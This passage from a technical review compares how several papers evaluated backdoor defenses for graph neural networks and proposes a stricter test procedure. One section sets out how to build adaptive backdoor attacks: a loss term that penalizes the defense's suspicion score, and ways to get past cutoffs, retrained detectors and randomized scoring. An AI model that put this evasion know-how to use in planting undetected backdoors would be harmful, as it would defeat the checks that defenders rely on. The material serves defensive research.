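| Flickr | 0% (160) | 0% (160) | 0% (80) | 0% (160) |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.01% (565) | 0% (565) | 0.01% (160) | 0% (565) |

RIGBD stopped UGBA in every test with 80 or more victims, but failed in three of the six tests with 40 or fewer. The 3.1% result on Cora is an odd success, because RIGBD had found only one of the ten victims there.

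RIGBD is fragile when there are few victims because it infers the target class from a single node, the one whose prediction shifts most. If a clean node with few neighbors has a larger shift than every victim, RIGBD can pick the wrong class and then unlearn correct labels. On PubMed, which has three classes, such a node would give the wrong class about two times in three.

The accuracy figures suggest that this happened. In the PubMed tests by Yang and colleagues, RIGBD lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 to 6.5 points under all four attacks, so it was penalizing the model on clean nodes. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern with UGBA on PubMed, where RIGBD found no victims and accuracy fell from 82.3% to 76.7%. The number of victims is therefore the most likely reason for the 95.88% in the opening table.

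Yang and colleagues blame redundant trigger edges instead, but the two UGBA runs they cite differ in both the number of victims and the similarity threshold, so the comparison cannot separate the causes.

Three of the four papers used 565 victims on OGB-arxiv, but their results for RIGBD against DPGBA differ. DPGBA's ASR was 61.5% in the test by Yang and colleagues and almost zero in the tests by Zhang and colleagues and by Pan and Chen. Redundant edges are a better explanation for this difference than the number of victims. The DPGBA triggers that Yang and colleagues generated on that graph connect to the victim by three edges, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat one edge as the normal case and two as a special test.

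Neither cause explains why GTA still had an ASR of 94.6% on OGB-arxiv after RIGBD was applied in the tests by Yang and colleagues. They used 565 victims and found that GTA acts there through a single influential node, which should be the easiest case for RIGBD. A problem with the cutoff or the implementation seems more likely than a weakness in RIGBD itself.

### A zero from a broken model

Liu and colleagues measured an ASR of 0% for RIGBD against DPGBA on PubMed, but the clean accuracy in the same row is 1.85%, compared with 33% for random guessing among three classes. The ASR alone doesn't show that the defense worked, because a model that never predicts the target class has an ASR of 0% even if it has learned nothing useful.

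The row probably doesn't describe PubMed. All three of its figures, including the 1.84% recovery rate, are identical to those for Cora. An accuracy of 1.85% matches 5 correct answers out of 270, the size of Cora's clean test set.

The detection results explain how the Cora model failed. RIGBD found all ten victim nodes with a precision of 1.82%, so it flagged about 550 nodes. This is a fifth of the dataset and roughly the size of the training and validation sets combined. If RIGBD flags every labeled node, the ordinary training term in its loss is empty, and the remaining term only trains the model to avoid the target class.

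RIGBD's published rule stops at two consecutive nodes with other labels, so it could hardly produce such a list on a graph with seven classes. The implementation in this test must have used a different cutoff. RIGBD's clean accuracy was also 2.35% against GTA on OGB-arxiv and 3.5% on Flickr under both SBA and GTA, so these zeros don't measure how well the defense works.

### Attack settings and cutoffs

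The number of victims cannot explain the conflicting results for Prune against DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, because three teams all used 565 victims and measured 90.47%, 0.16% and 90.86%. The stage accounts for the 90.86%, but the other two results, from Zhang and colleagues and from Pan and Chen, still differ by 90 points.

The two teams probably ran different versions of the attack. The DPGBA trigger nodes in Pan and Chen's tests had an average homophily of only 0.09 on OGB-arxiv, so Prune could easily find their edges. Zhang and Dai had shown that adding UGBA's cosine penalty to DPGBA keeps its ASR under Prune between 88.6% and 94.7%. Zhang and colleagues' 90.47% falls in that range, and the same lead author wrote both papers, so they may have included the penalty. The teams' results differ similarly on Cora, where the ASRs were 91.8% and 20.8%.

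"DPGBA" or "UGBA" in a results table doesn't fully identify an attack. Pan and Chen tuned the attacks' learning rates and network sizes and kept the official defaults for everything else. Yang and colleagues tuned the attacks for strength before applying any defense. Both choices are reasonable, but they can change how many edges a trigger has and how closely it resembles the victim node.

Cutoffs may contribute to the conflicting results, but readers can't confirm this from the published settings. Yang and colleagues chose each rival defense's settings on a validation set, without information about the test triggers, and describe this as favorable to the rivals. It is fair in that a real defender has no triggers either, but tuning for validation accuracy favors the mildest cutoff, since deleting fewer edges usually reduces accuracy less. A defense tuned this way may maintain high clean accuracy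 but leave ASR high.

A wrong cutoff cannot explain every failure, though. When Liu and colleagues ran OD against GTA on Cora, OD's cutoff was strict enough to catch every connecting trigger node, and the attack still succeeded.

### Models, averages and decimals

The choice of GNN explains little of the disagreement, because all four teams report their main results on a GCN. Zhang and colleagues also tested RIGBD on GAT and GraphSAGE, and the architecture affected the strength of the attack much more than the result of the defense. On Cora, GTA's ASR without a defense was 77.0% with GAT and 100% with GraphSAGE, but RIGBD reduced it to at most 0.2% for both.

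Averaging over architectures matters more when comparing these papers with older ones. In their 2023 tests of Prune, Dai and colleagues averaged results over three architectures, with 10 victims on Cora, 40 on PubMed and 160 on OGB-arxiv. Zhang and colleagues' ASRs for Prune against GTA and UGBA on these datasets match the 2023 averages to the first decimal in all six cases, such as 17.63% and 17.6% for GTA on Cora. A new experiment with one architecture and about four times as many victims would be very unlikely to reproduce them. The two papers share authors, and the later one probably reused the older figures. If so, its Prune and RIGBD rows come from different experiments.

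The number of runs also differs. Most of the Cora results from Liu and colleagues correspond to whole numbers of test nodes. For example, an ASR of 5.78% is 13 of the 225 triggered nodes outside the target class. Averages over several runs would rarely match whole numbers, so these look like single runs.

Some of the smallest figures cannot be literal percentages. Cora has about 270 triggered test nodes, so the smallest nonzero ASR averaged over five runs is about 0.07%, from one misclassified node in one run. Zhang and colleagues report 0.04% for OD and 0.01% for RIGBD. They may have printed fractions as percentages, in which case the true values are 4% and 1%. The defenses worked under either reading, but 4% is close to the share of nodes that a clean model assigns to the target class, and 0.04% is much lower.

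### Attacks designed against the defense

Even if all four teams had used identical settings, their tests would mostly show how defenses do against attacks that predate them. An adaptive attack takes the defense into account. If $s(g)$ is the suspicion score that a defense gives to a trigger $g$, and $\tau$ is its cutoff, the attacker trains the generator to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(g)+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ s(g)-\tau\big).$$

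The first term makes the trigger effective, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes detectability. UGBA's penalty has this form, with low cosine similarity as the suspicion score. DPGBA uses the same kind of penalty to evade OD, with a discriminator in place of a detector that the attacker cannot see.

Newer defenses make the score harder to compute, but an attacker has ways around this:

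- Sorting nodes and applying a cutoff give the generator no useful gradient, so the attacker works on the score that comes before them.
- A detector that trains on the poisoned graph changes whenever the triggers change, so the attacker has to retrain a copy of it every few steps.
- RIGBD's score depends on random edge deletions. The attacker can sample many deletions at each step and average the score over them.

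Before most graph backdoor defenses existed, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2022) examined seven popular defenses against attacks that add or delete edges, and designed attacks for each one. Most of the defenses, which included GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard, did little or no better than an undefended model. The paper's altered graphs were also released as a quick test for new defenses. A defense that fails on those graphs is weak, but one that passes may still fail against an attack designed for it.

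Researchers working on graph backdoors have followed this advice only in part. Liu and colleagues cited the 2022 study and tested SimGuard against triggers trained to differ from one another. Yang and colleagues tested PRAETORIAN against five attacks designed for it, and the highest ASR among those they consider practical was 18.1%. Pan and Chen tested CoGBD only against existing attacks.

If an adaptive attack does not work even without the defense, as with the combined attack that was hardest for PRAETORIAN to detect, a low ASR with the defense is weak evidence that the defense works. The attacker may have set $\lambda$ too high.

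An attacker can try several values of $\lambda$ and use the best one, so a summary across attack settings should report the highest ASR, not the average. For SimGuard, the highest is 81.8%, from the one adaptive run that may contain an error. Until someone repeats that run, a cautious defender should use 81.8%.

A defense's designers are also not the people most motivated to break it. A separate attack paper introduced BA-Logic, which evades RIGBD on OGB-arxiv. The 2022 study was informative largely because it attacked defenses designed by other people.

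### A test procedure

A defender can avoid most of these problems by following a fixed procedure. The defender can take the first two steps without deciding which attack to expect, and their results are the reference points for all the later steps.

1. **Run the defense on a clean graph.** Compare its accuracy with that of an ordinary GNN on the same split. Pan and Chen did this for CoGBD and found changes between −0.8 points on PubMed and +0.3 on OGB-arxiv. Record how many nodes or edges the defense removes, too, because a method that flags hundreds of nodes here will also do so in use.

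2. **Attach triggers to a model that trained on clean data.** The ASR of this model shows how much of the attack does not depend on poisoning. DPGBA reached 34.7% on Cora in such a test. If a defense that cleans only the training graph ends at 35%, it has removed the backdoor, and only unlearning or cleaning the unseen graph can lower the ASR further. Measure how often the clean model picks the target class without triggers as well.

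3. **Choose the cutoffs, then fix them.** Use only information that a real defender would have. Run each defense that can work at prediction in two versions, one that cleans only the training graph and one that cleans both graphs, and report them separately.

4. **Vary the number of victims.** Use at least 10, 40 and 160 on Cora, and scale up for larger graphs. A defense can be weak at either end. The one-node version of DPGBA with correctly labeled victims did best against PRAETORIAN with 10 victims and had an ASR of 0% with 160. UGBA's victims were harder for CoGBD to find as their number grew. It found 80% of 113 victims on OGB-arxiv but 59% of 1,017, and the ASR reached its highest value, 5.4%, with the largest number.

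5. **Use triggers that pass different filters.** UGBA covers triggers similar to the victim, DPGBA covers in-distribution triggers, and SPEAR covers triggers in the node's own features. For attacks that add nodes, test one connecting edge and three. State the similarity threshold, the number of connecting edges and any added penalty, since the name of the attack does not determine them.

6. **Design an adaptive attack.** Start from the attack that did best in the previous step, add a penalty on the defense's own score and try several weights. Report the ASR with and without the defense at each weight, and take the highest defended ASR as the result. Someone who did not design the defense should ideally do this step.

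7. **Report ASR, clean accuracy and recovery together.** The recovery rate catches damage that the other two can miss. A defender who looked only at the ASR would call OD a success against GTA on OGB-arxiv in the tests by Liu and colleagues, although clean accuracy collapsed and almost none of the triggered nodes returned to their earlier class.

Five runs are too few when a defense either works completely or fails completely in each run. If it fails in 20% of runs, there is a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) that five runs show no failure, and fourteen runs bring that below 5%. On Cora, where a GCN trains in seconds, even 50 runs are practical for most defenses. The results should include every run's ASR, or at least the number of runs in which the attack succeeded, because an average of 40% can come from a defense that always works partly or from one that fails completely in two runs out of five.
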